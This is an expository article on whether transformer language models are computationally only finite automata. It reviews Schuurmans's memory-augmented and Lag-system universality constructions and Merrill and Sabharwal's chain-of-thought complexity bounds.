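# Are large language models only finite automata? The replies of Schuurmans and of Merrill and Sabharwal

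## The objection: bounded context and fixed depth

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which reads a limited amount of text at a time and passes it through a fixed number of processing stages. Computer scientists sort machines into classes by the problems they can solve. A common objection to language models is that these two limits put transformers in a weak class, so they cannot be generally intelligent.

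Two influential replies accept most of the mathematics behind the objection. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model with an external memory can run any algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) measured in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how much computational power a transformer gains from the text it writes before it answers.

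### Tokens, layers and the context window

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "walked" may split into "walk" and "ed". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token. Inside a layer, a step called attention mixes information between positions in the text, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the last vector of the last layer to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

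The designers choose the number of layers, and training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. Both normally stay the same whatever a user asks. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. A model's chain of thought consists of the tokens it writes and then reads before it answers. A one-pass transformer answers straight after reading its input, without a chain of thought.

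### Finite automata and Turing machines

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states and no other memory. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Two states are enough to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, since the machine only has to switch state at every 1. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise.

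Balanced brackets do not form a regular language. To check them, a machine has to track how many brackets are still open. An automaton with 100 states must end up in the same state for two different counts between 0 and 100, so it will treat both alike and give a wrong answer for one of them.

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules, as a finite automaton does, but it can also read and write a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads one symbol on the tape, and the table specifies, for that symbol and the machine's current state, which symbol to write, whether to move one place left or right, and which state comes next. A Turing machine can handle the brackets because its tape can hold a count of any size. Some Turing machines are universal, or Turing-complete, meaning that they can run any algorithm given enough memory and time.

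### The counting argument

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a context window of *N* tokens. It has *V* + *V*² + … + *V*^*N* possible inputs, which is barely more than *V*^*N*. If the model is deterministic, the same input always leads to the same next token, so a finite table with about *V*^*N* rows would reproduce all its outputs. With *V* = 50,000 and *N* = 4,096, the window size in Schuurmans's paper, the table has roughly 10^19,247 rows.

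The model can be viewed as an automaton whose states are the possible contents of its window. Writing a token moves the model from one state to another, provided some fixed rule, such as dropping the oldest token, keeps the text within the window. Without new input, the model must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In his abstract, Schuurmans states the premise that a deterministic model that reads strings of bounded length is "equivalent to a finite automaton, hence computationally limited".

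Real chatbots often choose among likely tokens at random. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this field, points out that the computation inside the model is still deterministic and that randomness enters only when the software selects a token. Random selection makes the path between states unpredictable but adds no states. Enlarging the window to a million tokens raises the exponent in the number of states from about 19,000 to about 4.7 million, but the number is still finite.

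The counting argument is sound, and it distinguishes language models from Turing machines, but it does not distinguish them from ordinary computers. A window of 4,096 tokens holds about 64,000 bits, or eight kilobytes. A laptop holds far more, but its memory is also finite, so by the same argument it is a finite automaton.

### The fixed-depth argument

The other version of the objection is that the number of consecutive steps is fixed. A one-pass transformer with 80 layers applies all 80 in sequence, however hard the question is. A longer input requires more arithmetic, because attention compares more pairs of tokens, but the extra work happens in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one pass as a circuit that grows wider with the input but never deeper.

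A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a one-pass transformer with log precision can solve only problems in TC0. Such proofs use the fact that a small constant-depth circuit can reproduce the sums, averages and other operations of a single layer. Stacking one such circuit per layer gives a circuit that also has constant depth, because the number of layers does not depend on the input.

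Log precision means that the number of bits used for each number inside the model grows with the logarithm of the text length. Identifying one of 4,096 positions takes 12 bits, and identifying one of a million takes 20. Earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete allowed numbers of unlimited precision, which Merrill and Sabharwal consider unrealistic. But with a constant number of bits, a model cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, and its power falls to a class below TC0.

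Several larger classes help to show what TC0 leaves out. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it.

| Class | What defines it | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with majority gates | Multiply two whole numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length | Decide whether a series of rearrangements of five objects restores their original order |
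| L | Turing machines whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input length | Decide whether a path joins two points in a network |
| NL | The same memory, for machines that may guess and that accept if some series of guesses succeeds | Decide whether a path joins two points when all links run one way |
| P | Turing machines whose running time is polynomial in the input length | Given a context-free grammar (a set of rewriting rules) and a string, decide whether the grammar generates the string |

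The examples for NC1, L, NL and P are among the hardest problems in their classes, so a TC0 solution to any one of them would put its whole class in TC0. Most complexity theorists doubt that this can happen, but nobody has ruled it out. Kolaitis and Sengupta record that, as of August 2026, even whether TC0 equals P is an open question. TC0 might therefore also equal NC1, which lies between them. So the claim that a one-pass transformer cannot track rearrangements of five objects depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, and the claim about grammars depends on TC0 differing from P.

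At least one limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, like the determinant but with every minus sign turned into a plus. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) lists computing the permanent as a problem known to lie outside TC0, so no log-precision one-pass transformer can do it for tables of every size.

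The words "of every size" are essential. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their limits concern exact solutions on inputs that are "large enough", and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. Experiments by He and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained small transformers to multiply a sequence of elements from a finite group, a task in the same family as the five-object problem. Models without a chain of thought were accurate only up to a certain sequence length, and models with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences.

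### Two different idealisations

The bounded-context and fixed-depth arguments simplify the real system in incompatible ways, but people often treat fixed depth as a further reason for calling a language model a finite automaton.

The counting argument caps the length of the input. Under that cap, a finite list of answers solves every problem, so the classes in the table no longer differ. Strobl and colleagues make this point when they explain why theorists let strings grow without limit: "Fixing a maximum length makes all languages finite, collapsing many language classes into one." They add that the practical maximum keeps rising and that some theoretical limits appear to show up even at modest lengths. For instance, transformers failed to learn to tell whether strings of 2 to 50 symbols contained an odd number of 1s.

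The fixed-depth argument drops the cap and allows the transformer only one pass. The machine's description then sets no limit on input length, as with a finite automaton, although Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real windows have a fixed limit. Under this idealisation, a one-pass transformer is not a finite automaton, because it can decide whether more than half the symbols in a string are 1s. That task requires unlimited counting, which no finite automaton can do. But if TC0 differs from NC1, as is probably the case, the transformer cannot simulate every finite automaton. In particular, it cannot solve the five-object problem, which a finite automaton solves with 120 states, one for each possible order of the objects.

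An objector cannot simply combine the two results. A finite table exists only if the context window is fixed, and theorems about growing inputs do not apply to a fixed window.

### From a weak machine to limited intelligence

Neither argument mentions intelligence, but several researchers have made that connection in different ways. In slides for a March 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, objected that language models have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output" and hence "weak representational power". On another slide he wrote that they "can not approach human-level intelligence", but the reasons listed beside it are limited world models, planning and reasoning, so fixed computation is only part of his case. He restated the conclusion in December 2025 on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's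 *EP20* (2025), saying that the plan to reach superintelligence by scaling up language models is "just never going to work".

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, draws a narrower conclusion, about planning and reasoning by the model alone. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a system which takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", and they propose pairing models with external programs that check their plans. Their example is the question whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A search can eventually confirm every "yes" but may run for ever when the answer is "no", while a model asked for a yes or no takes no longer over a hard case than over an easy one. They set chain of thought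 aside because it changes the original prompt or training. The example shows that some questions need open-ended time, although no Turing machine can settle all questions of this kind either. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) connects this to reasoning because, he says, principled reasoning often involves computationally hard inference or search.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, count arithmetic operations instead of depth. A model reading *N* tokens, each a vector of *d* numbers, performs about *N*²·*d* operations whatever the text is. They fed a small Llama model several 17-token prompts on different subjects, and each took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations. From this they infer that a model must fail at any task that needs more operations than it performs, and they suggest that the same threshold can be thought of as bounding its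 "intelligence". They doubt that models with long chains of thought escape this limit, since each step takes the same number of operations and the token budget is too small for many tasks, but they grant that several models working together can do more.

They claim in their theorem that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks that require computation growing with the cube of *n*, a quantity given in the prompt and smaller than *N*. This claim is too strong, because *n*³ can exceed *N*²·*d* only when *n* is larger than *d*, which is in the thousands for large models. The counting argument therefore doesn't cover smaller values of *n*.

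None of these authors sets out the full route from computational class to general intelligence. Written as an argument, it needs five premises:

1. The system whose intelligence is in question is the language model alone, with no memory beyond its context window.
2. That system does a fixed number of consecutive steps of work before it answers.
3. A deterministic system that fits premise 1 is a finite automaton, and a log-precision transformer that fits premise 2 stays inside TC0.
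4. Whatever its weights, a machine of either kind cannot solve certain problems exactly at every input size.
5. General intelligence requires the ability to solve such problems exactly at every input size.

The conclusion is that a language model cannot be generally intelligent. The counting argument uses premise 1 but not premise 2, while the fixed-depth argument depends on premise 2. Schuurmans's external memory removes the condition in premise 1, and the intermediate tokens that Merrill and Sabharwal study remove the one in premise 2. People also dispute premise 1 over whether the context window is part of the model. Premise 3 rests on proof, as does premise 4 for finite automata, but for TC0 most of premise 4 depends on the conjectures above.

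Premise 5 has the least support. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the fixed work per token is a reason to expect less danger from AI in the near term. One commenter replied that a human with finite time to think also does a bounded amount of computation. Another observed that a bigger model can do more in one pass, so any given model is limited by the size of a problem, not the kind. If premise 5 is read strictly, a person without pen and paper lacks general intelligence, because they cannot multiply million-digit numbers. An objector can weaken the premise to cover only the problem sizes that matter in practice, but must then show that premise 4 holds for those sizes, and theorems about unlimited inputs do not show this.

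## Schuurmans's reply: give the model a memory

Schuurmans replies to the objection's first premise, that the language model works alone. In his 2023 paper, he connected an existing model to an external store of text and showed that the combined system can simulate a universal Turing machine. He used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, which has 540 billion weights, and did not change any of them.

### One cycle of the system

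The design copies an ordinary computer that keeps its program in memory. The language model serves as the processor, and the memory is a dictionary, which stores values under names. The entry `op` holds the next prompt, the entry `i` holds the position of the tape head, and each cell of the simulated tape has an entry under its number.

A short Python program carries text between the model and the dictionary. It repeats five steps:

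1. Fetch the prompt stored under `op`, and stop if the entry is the word `halt`.
2. Find every pattern of the form `@[name]` in the prompt and replace it with the value stored under that name.
3. Send the prompt to the model and collect the output.
4. Replace every pattern of the form `%[name]` in the output in the same way.
5. Find assignments such as `x="1"` and changes such as `i+=1` in the output, and update the dictionary accordingly.

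One of the assignments always gives `op` a new value, so the model's output determines which prompt comes next.

### Three steps of a universal machine

The universal machine is U15,2, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. It is one of the smallest known, with 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. The 0 is also the blank symbol. The machine starts in state A and halts when it reads a 1 in state J. To run another algorithm on it, a user encodes that algorithm and its input on the tape.

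A blank tape codes for nothing useful, but it is enough to show how the machine moves. Suppose the head starts at cell 0.

| Step | Cell | State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| 2 | 1 | B | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| 3 | 2 | C | 0 | 0 | left | G |

After the third step the head is back at cell 1, where it will read the 1 that it wrote in step 2.

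Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. Every prompt opens with the same worked examples, which show the model how assignments and if-then conditions work. The last three lines are specific to the state. In step 2, after the program has filled in the symbol from cell 1, these lines read as follows.

| Line of the prompt | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `result = " op="%[C]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "` | By default, go to state C, write 1 and move right |
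| `if 0==1 then result = " op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "` | If the symbol under the head is 1, go to state A instead, write 1 and move right |
| `$result` | Give the result that applies |

The 0 after "if" is the symbol from the tape. Since 0 does not equal 1, the default applies, and the model returned the correct output, `" op="%[C]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "`. The program then replaces `%[i]` with the head position, which is 1, and stores the symbol 1 in cell 1. It increases `i` to 2 and puts the prompt for state C in `op`.

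### Why 29 checks cover a run of any length

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations. In state F the machine does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the prompt for F needs no condition, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans sent all 29 to the model and printed the outputs, all of them correct, in his paper.

The rest of the proof is by induction. At the start, the dictionary matches the tape, head position and state of U15,2. Suppose they match at the beginning of some cycle. The program sends one of the 29 prompts, the model returns the output that Schuurmans checked, and the program changes the dictionary just as U15,2 changes its tape, head position and state. The two therefore match at the end of that cycle, and so after any number of cycles. A long run never produces a new prompt, because each prompt contains only the instructions for the current state and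 a single symbol. The head position and the rest of the tape stay in the dictionary.

This works only if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. Schuurmans set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software selects tokens, to zero, so that it always selects the most probable one. With random selection, 29 correct outputs would be only a sample. If the model made a mistake in one call out of a thousand, it would complete 1,000 steps without error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

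The proof also rests on the observed behaviour of one model. Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that the checks are experimental evidence and that Schuurmans gives no theoretical account of how a transformer carries out each step. Anyone who wants the same result for another model has to run the checks again.

Schuurmans admits that the behaviour was "brittle" and that he did not succeed with every model he considered. Even Flan-U-PaLM seemed to need very terse prompts. Conditions gave him the most trouble. He could not get reliable answers to if-then-else instructions, so each prompt gives a default and then at most one exception. He could not directly simulate a smaller universal machine, U6,4, which has six states and four symbols, because it needs three conditions for each state. The workaround, which added extra states, was much harder to follow. He expected better models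 to ease these problems.

### Does the memory do all the work?

An obvious criticism is that the memory supplies the universality, and the model is just a lookup table that uses far more computation than it needs. A Turing machine is already a finite automaton with a tape, so it is no surprise that a finite automaton can become universal when given unlimited memory. The model only has to reproduce a table with 29 entries, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. Even the program's own splicing step could replace the model. If the dictionary held each row of the table under a name such as `A0`, a pattern nested three levels deep could fetch the right row.

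The general worry about such systems, as Cui and colleagues state it, is that if the software around a transformer can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does.

Schuurmans avoided that extreme case by restricting the code between model and memory to work that a finite automaton can do, such as matching patterns and adding one to a number. Unlimited nesting of patterns would have gone beyond this, so he used at most two levels. As a result, the pattern-matching code, which he calls parsers, cannot run arbitrary algorithms without the dictionary. He also stresses that he did not change the model's weights. Earlier proofs of universality chose weights to make the proof work, so they did not apply to any language model that people were using.

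The criticism refutes any claim that the model itself supplies the power. But the objection to language models is broader, and the construction does answer it. Even if the model is a finite automaton, that does not limit what a system containing it can compute, just as it does not for a laptop's processor, which also depends on separate memory. The construction is an idealisation, however, because the dictionary must be able to grow without limit.

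### Replacing the parsers with a long text

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) concede in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that the parsers "weakened" the earlier result by taking over part of the computation. Their new construction has no parsers or dictionary. Its only memory is one long text, which the model reads and extends.

In ordinary use, the window follows the end of the text, and the oldest tokens drop out of it permanently. The new procedure starts the window at the beginning of the text. At each step, it appends the model's output to the end of the text and moves the window along by one symbol. For a text that fits inside the window, this is the same as ordinary generation. For a longer one, the authors acknowledge that it might seem "peculiar", since the model was trained to predict the token right after the window, and the new token may land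 thousands of places further on.

A model that runs this way behaves like a Lag system, a type of machine that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a finite list of rules, each of which pairs a string of *N* symbols with an output. At every step the system finds the rule that matches the first *N* symbols of its text, appends that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. It stops when no rule matches.

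Suppose every rule simply copies the first symbol to the end. A text of four symbols then goes round in a circle:

a b c d → b c d a → c d a b → d a b c → a b c d

Computer scientists call this a circular queue. Every symbol eventually comes back to the front, so a window of two symbols can reach every symbol in a text of any length.

To simulate a Turing machine, Schuurmans and colleagues pack three pieces of information into each symbol: the content of one tape cell, the machine's state if the head is at that cell, and a marker that helps move the head. Most steps just copy a symbol to the back of the queue. When the cell with the head reaches the front, a rule rewrites its content and state as the Turing machine would.

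### Why some steps must produce two symbols

If each step deletes one symbol and appends one, the text never changes length, so the system has only as much memory as its input takes up. Theorists call a Turing machine with this restriction a linear bounded automaton. It can do far more than a finite automaton, including checking whether brackets balance in text of any length, but it cannot simulate every Turing machine.

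The text must therefore be able to grow. The symbol # marks the end of the tape that the machine has used so far. When the head moves right and lands on #, a rule appends two symbols, a blank cell and a new #, while the system deletes only one. A language model can append two symbols because it keeps writing until it produces a stop token, which the software then discards.

### The 2,027 rules

Applying the method to U15,2 gives 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules produce two symbols. Schuurmans and his coauthors gave each symbol its own pair of tokens and wrote a single system prompt, a fixed text that precedes every input, listing all the rules. They tested gemini-1.5-pro-001, a publicly released Google model, by sending it the system prompt followed by the two symbols that each rule should match. With the temperature at zero and all random seeds fixed, the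 model gave the right output in all 2,027 cases. An induction like the one for the 29 prompts extends this result to runs of any length.

The model thus looks up a rule in a list it is given. This removes the parsers but hardly answers the criticism about memory. The unlimited memory is now a text instead of a dictionary, and software outside the model still has to store that text, move the window and repeat the system prompt. The paper's own corollaries show that the procedure requires little of a model, since a simple table that predicts each symbol from the three before it can also run any algorithm under the same procedure.

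### The cost of a step to the right

The simulation is also extremely slow because information in the queue travels easily in only one direction. Each rule reads two neighbouring symbols and replaces the left one, so a cell's new symbol can depend on the cell to its right but not on the one to its left.

That suits a move to the left. The cell with the head gets a marker, and on the next pass through the queue the state moves to the cell to the left of the marker. If the text has *n* symbols, the move takes 2*n* steps.

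For a move to the right, the signal has to travel leftwards around the entire circle to reach the cell to the right of the head. A marker advances one place per trip through the text, so a full circuit takes about *n*² steps. One circuit is not enough, because the procedure also has to determine where the marker should stop. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with two moving markers, which they compare to the hands of a clock. The fast one keeps circling and pushes the slow one along one place on every circuit. After about *n* circuits, the slow marker reaches the cell to the right of the head. The head's cell can detect it there, and sends one last signal around the circle to indicate that it has arrived.

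A move to the right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* steps in total, or slightly more when the tape has to grow. With 10 symbols, a move to the left takes 20 steps and a move to the right takes 840. With 1,000 symbols, they take 2,000 and about a billion. Each step is a call to a large language model. The proof still holds, because universality only concerns what a machine can eventually compute, but the method is impractical. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, greatly reduced the number of steps for transformers whose weights the designer chooses.

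### Universal before training

The 2024 paper ends with the "admittedly extreme" conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer before any training. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) provides evidence for this conjecture.

They first repeated the earlier result with a more compact set of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Google had retired the Gemini model, and outsiders could no longer verify the checks, so they switched to Llama 4, whose weights Meta had published. They used an automated search to find a system prompt that made the model apply every rule correctly.

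They then tried small networks with random weights. Such a network cannot follow a written prompt, so they trained a codebook, which consists of one network that turns each symbol into an input for the random network and another that turns the output back into a symbol. They left the random network unchanged. They tested three architectures with 30 random starting points each, and once the vectors inside the networks were 64 numbers long, every run found a codebook that got all 1,857 rules right. The codebook accounts for part of this success, because its training used the same rules as targets. But it encodes one symbol at a time, so the random network still has to combine the two symbols that a rule matches.

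Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", their word for how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the computation a user wants, but does not give the model its computational power. They also argue that reported failures at planning and reasoning, including those that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, cannot be due to inherent computational limits. This second claim holds only for a model whose text can keep growing and that can take as many steps as it needs. The fixed-depth argument still applies to a model that must answer in one pass.

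Their finding also weakens any argument from universality to intelligence. If a small random network is universal, universality cannot be what separates a capable model from a useless one. Schuurmans has since turned to a more practical gap. IMSI's *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mathematics institute's account of one of his talks, reports that he contrasted knowing of a procedure with knowing how to do it, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method for finding the shortest path through a network, as his example.

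## Merrill and Sabharwal's reply: count the intermediate steps

Schuurmans placed the missing memory outside the model, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal based their reply on the chain of thought. Each intermediate token takes another pass through all the layers, so the number of consecutive steps is no longer fixed, contrary to the objection's second premise.

### Power as a function of chain length

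Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) intermediate tokens on inputs of length *n*. A problem is a yes-or-no question about a string, such as whether it contains an odd number of 1s. If *t*(*n*) = *n*², the transformer may write 100 intermediate tokens for an input of 10 symbols and a million for an input of 1,000. Its weights stay the same for every *n*, but its precision may grow with the logarithm of *n* + *t*(*n*).

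| Intermediate tokens | Example for *n* = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Only problems in L |
| Linear | 1,000 | All regular languages, but nothing beyond context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

The context-sensitive languages are a large class that includes every set of strings a Turing machine can recognise with memory proportional to the length of the input.

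Kolaitis and Sengupta give a tighter limit on logarithmic chains than the table does. They show that a log-precision transformer with such a chain stays inside TC0. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only *n* different chains of length log₂ *n*, so a constant-depth circuit can test all of them in parallel and pick the one the model would write. Merrill and Sabharwal had found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain would help.

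### Where the limits come from

The table follows from two general bounds, in which ⊆ means "lies within":

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

TIME(*t*) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and SPACE(*s*) is the set it can solve with about *s* cells of memory. There is also an upper bound on time, because a Turing machine can simulate a transformer with *t* intermediate tokens in about *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

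The left-hand bound holds because a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes.

The memory bound comes from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. The machine has to store the *t* tokens written so far, but it needs only about log *n* more cells to compute the next token, because a single pass lies within TC0 and therefore within L. It can then erase those cells and reuse them for the token after that.

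The time bound comes from counting comparisons. The transformer makes *n* + *t* passes, and each pass compares one position with at most *n* + *t* others. This gives about (*n* + *t*)² comparisons, which is at most twice *n*² + *t*². Each comparison is quick because the numbers are short.

With a linear number of intermediate steps, the memory bound is proportional to *n*, so the transformer can recognize only context-sensitive languages. With a polynomial number of steps, the time bound is also polynomial, so the transformer can recognize only languages in P. The left-hand bound shows that it can recognize all of them.

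The bounds also cover chain lengths in between. About *n*² tokens are enough to decide whether a path joins two points in a network of one-way links, a problem a one-pass transformer probably cannot solve. A chain of linear length cannot recognize every context-free language unless an algorithm exists that does so in about *n*² time.

These results show how much computation a given number of tokens allows. They do not by themselves prove universality, since even with a polynomial number of tokens, a model cannot solve any problem that takes more than polynomial time. A universal machine needs a chain whose length is not limited in advance. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the model then also needs a special token that ends the run.

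### Parity, one token at a time

The simplest simulation is of a finite automaton, such as the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. Given the input 1011, the model writes the automaton's successive states (even, odd, odd, even, odd) and then whether the string is accepted.

| Last token written | Input symbol retrieved | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | even |
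| even | 1 | odd |
| odd | 0 | odd |
| odd | 1 | even |
| even | 1 | odd |
| odd | none left | accept |

To write the next state, the model needs the current state, which is the token it has just written, and the next unread symbol, which it retrieves by attention. The small network inside a layer then applies the automaton's transition table. The model reads each new state from the text at the next step, so a longer input needs more tokens but no more layers.

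Parity is an easy example to follow, but it does not show that the chain adds power. Parity is in TC0, because a circuit with majority gates can count all the 1s at once, so the limit on one-pass transformers does not rule out their computing it. Showing that the chain adds power requires a harder automaton, such as the 120-state one for the five-object problem, and even then the result depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

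### A Turing machine as a list of changes

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer records only what changes at each step of the Turing machine. Each token gives the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moves. Copying out the whole tape after every step would make the chain very long.

The first three steps of U15,2, the universal machine that Schuurmans used, become these tokens:

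| Token | New state | Symbol written | Move | Cell changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | right | 0 |
| 2 | C | 1 | right | 1 |
| 3 | G | 0 | left | 2 |

The last column is not part of the token, but the model can work it out from the earlier moves. It produces the fourth token as follows:

1. Add up the moves. Two to the right and one to the left put the head at cell 1.
2. Find the latest token that changed cell 1, which is token 2.
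3. Take the symbol from that token, which is 1. If no token has changed the cell, it is blank.
4. Apply the machine's rule for state G and symbol 1, and write the result as token 4.

The full construction handles several tapes, one of which holds the input.

Each Turing machine step takes one token, because attention can retrieve any earlier token directly. This avoids the slow cycling through the queue in the single-text construction by Schuurmans and his coauthors. But the context window has to hold the input and the entire chain.

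### The layer-norm hash

Attention complicates adding up the moves because it computes averages. After *i* tokens, the model has the head position divided by *i*. Cell 3 therefore appears as 0.3 after 10 tokens and as 0.15 after 20, and the model has to map both numbers to the same cell.

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. Layer normalisation, or layer norm, is a standard transformer operation that shifts a vector's entries so that they average zero and then scales the vector to a fixed length. The model pairs each average with 1/*i*, which it can also compute by attention. This gives (0.3, 0.1) after 10 tokens and (0.15, 0.05) after 20. Both pairs point in the same direction as (3, 1), so they become identical once the model scales them to length 1. The construction also includes the negative of each number, so the entries already average zero before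 layer norm is applied.

Attention compares two of these vectors by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. For cells *q* and *k*, the match score is

(*qk* + 1) / √((*q*² + 1)(*k*² + 1)),

which equals 1 only if *q* = *k*. The score is 1 for 3 against 3 and about 0.990 for 3 against 2. For 1000 against 999, it is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³.

The gap between a true match and a near miss shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the cell number. Each doubling of that number requires about four more bits, so the precision has to grow with the length of the text, but logarithmic growth is enough. A standard 32-bit number already cannot distinguish 65 from 64, because it rounds the near miss's score to exactly 1. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) also warns that rounding can break log-precision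 constructions at small context lengths, even with 32 bits.

A machine may also write to the same cell many times, and all the matching tokens then score 1. To find the latest one, the model subtracts a small penalty that shrinks for later tokens. The penalty must stay below the gap between the scores of neighbouring cells, or a recent change to a neighbouring cell could outscore an older change to the correct cell.

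### What the simulation assumes

The Turing machine simulation depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Usual practice | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated attention: the best-scoring positions share all the attention equally | Softmax attention gives every position some weight | To retrieve one token without interference from others |
| Strict causal masking: a token attends only to earlier tokens | A token also attends to itself | To stop the search for the latest match from returning the current token |
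| Projected pre-norm: a layer can select part of a vector before normalising it | The layer normalises the whole vector | To compute the hash from just a few numbers |
| Log precision | The number of bits is fixed | To tell neighbouring cells apart |
| Weights built for each machine | Training produces one set of weights for many tasks | To store the machine's rules |

The upper bounds on time and memory hold without the first three assumptions or specially built weights, so they apply to ordinary transformers more directly than the simulation does. The simulation shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

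### The forerunner

The method of rebuilding a tape from past steps goes back to Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*. They had announced the result in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Their transformer had one layer that read the input and three that produced the output. It used the same idealised form of attention and received the numbers *n*, 1/*n* and 1/*n*² as labels for position *n*. To read a tape cell, it looked up the last symbol written there.

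Pérez and colleagues also showed that a run of *T* steps needs only about log *T* bits of precision and at most *T* output vectors. They had therefore already established much of the lower bound TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) for their design. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the construction to the decoder-only design of most current language models, in which one stack of layers both reads the input and produces the output. They also removed the need for the position labels and proved the upper bounds.

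### Which assumptions later proofs removed

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a single transformer that can compute any computable function without new weights for each machine. The prompt supplies a suitable program, written with an alphabet of 23 tokens.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed the need for growing precision. Their transformer has a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits. It treats its window as a circular queue, and the window grows with the simulated machine's memory use instead of its running time. For longer inputs, an explicit formula changes only the relative positional encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are. Critics can still ask whether a transformer with a growing window is one model or a family of models.

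A window that grows with memory can be much shorter than one that grows with time. Li and Wang cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams that about √(*t* log *t*) cells are enough to simulate any *t*-step Turing machine, although the simulation may take much longer. The theorem also weakens Merrill and Sabharwal's case that their memory bound was nearly the best possible, because they had argued that a much smaller bound would require a fundamental advance of this kind.

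With the queue, simulating each Turing machine step takes about *s* tokens, where *s* is the number of memory cells. In their follow-up paper, Li and Wang reduced this to *s*^*c*, where *c* can be as close to zero as desired if the model has enough layers and attention heads (units that each perform attention separately). For a two-tape machine, *c* is 0.002 when the model has 6,000 heads across all its layers.

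In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) replace saturated attention with softmax attention, though they multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the text length. They simulate counter machines, which store whole numbers and can only change them by fixed amounts and compare them with zero. Softmax attention suits these machines because it can count tokens without singling one out. To decide parity, for example, the model keeps writing a token meaning "subtract two" and checks whether the remaining count reaches exactly zero. Without a relative positional encoding, the construction cannot recognise palindromes, but with one it can simulate any Turing machine.

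Brösamle and Eckstein proved their result for softmax attention with heavily rounded numbers. The number of layers and the length of the vectors, rather than the precision, grow with the logarithm of the running time. In a second version, the model regularly writes a summary of the tapes and continues from the summary alone, so its size and window depend on memory use rather than running time. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for windows of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

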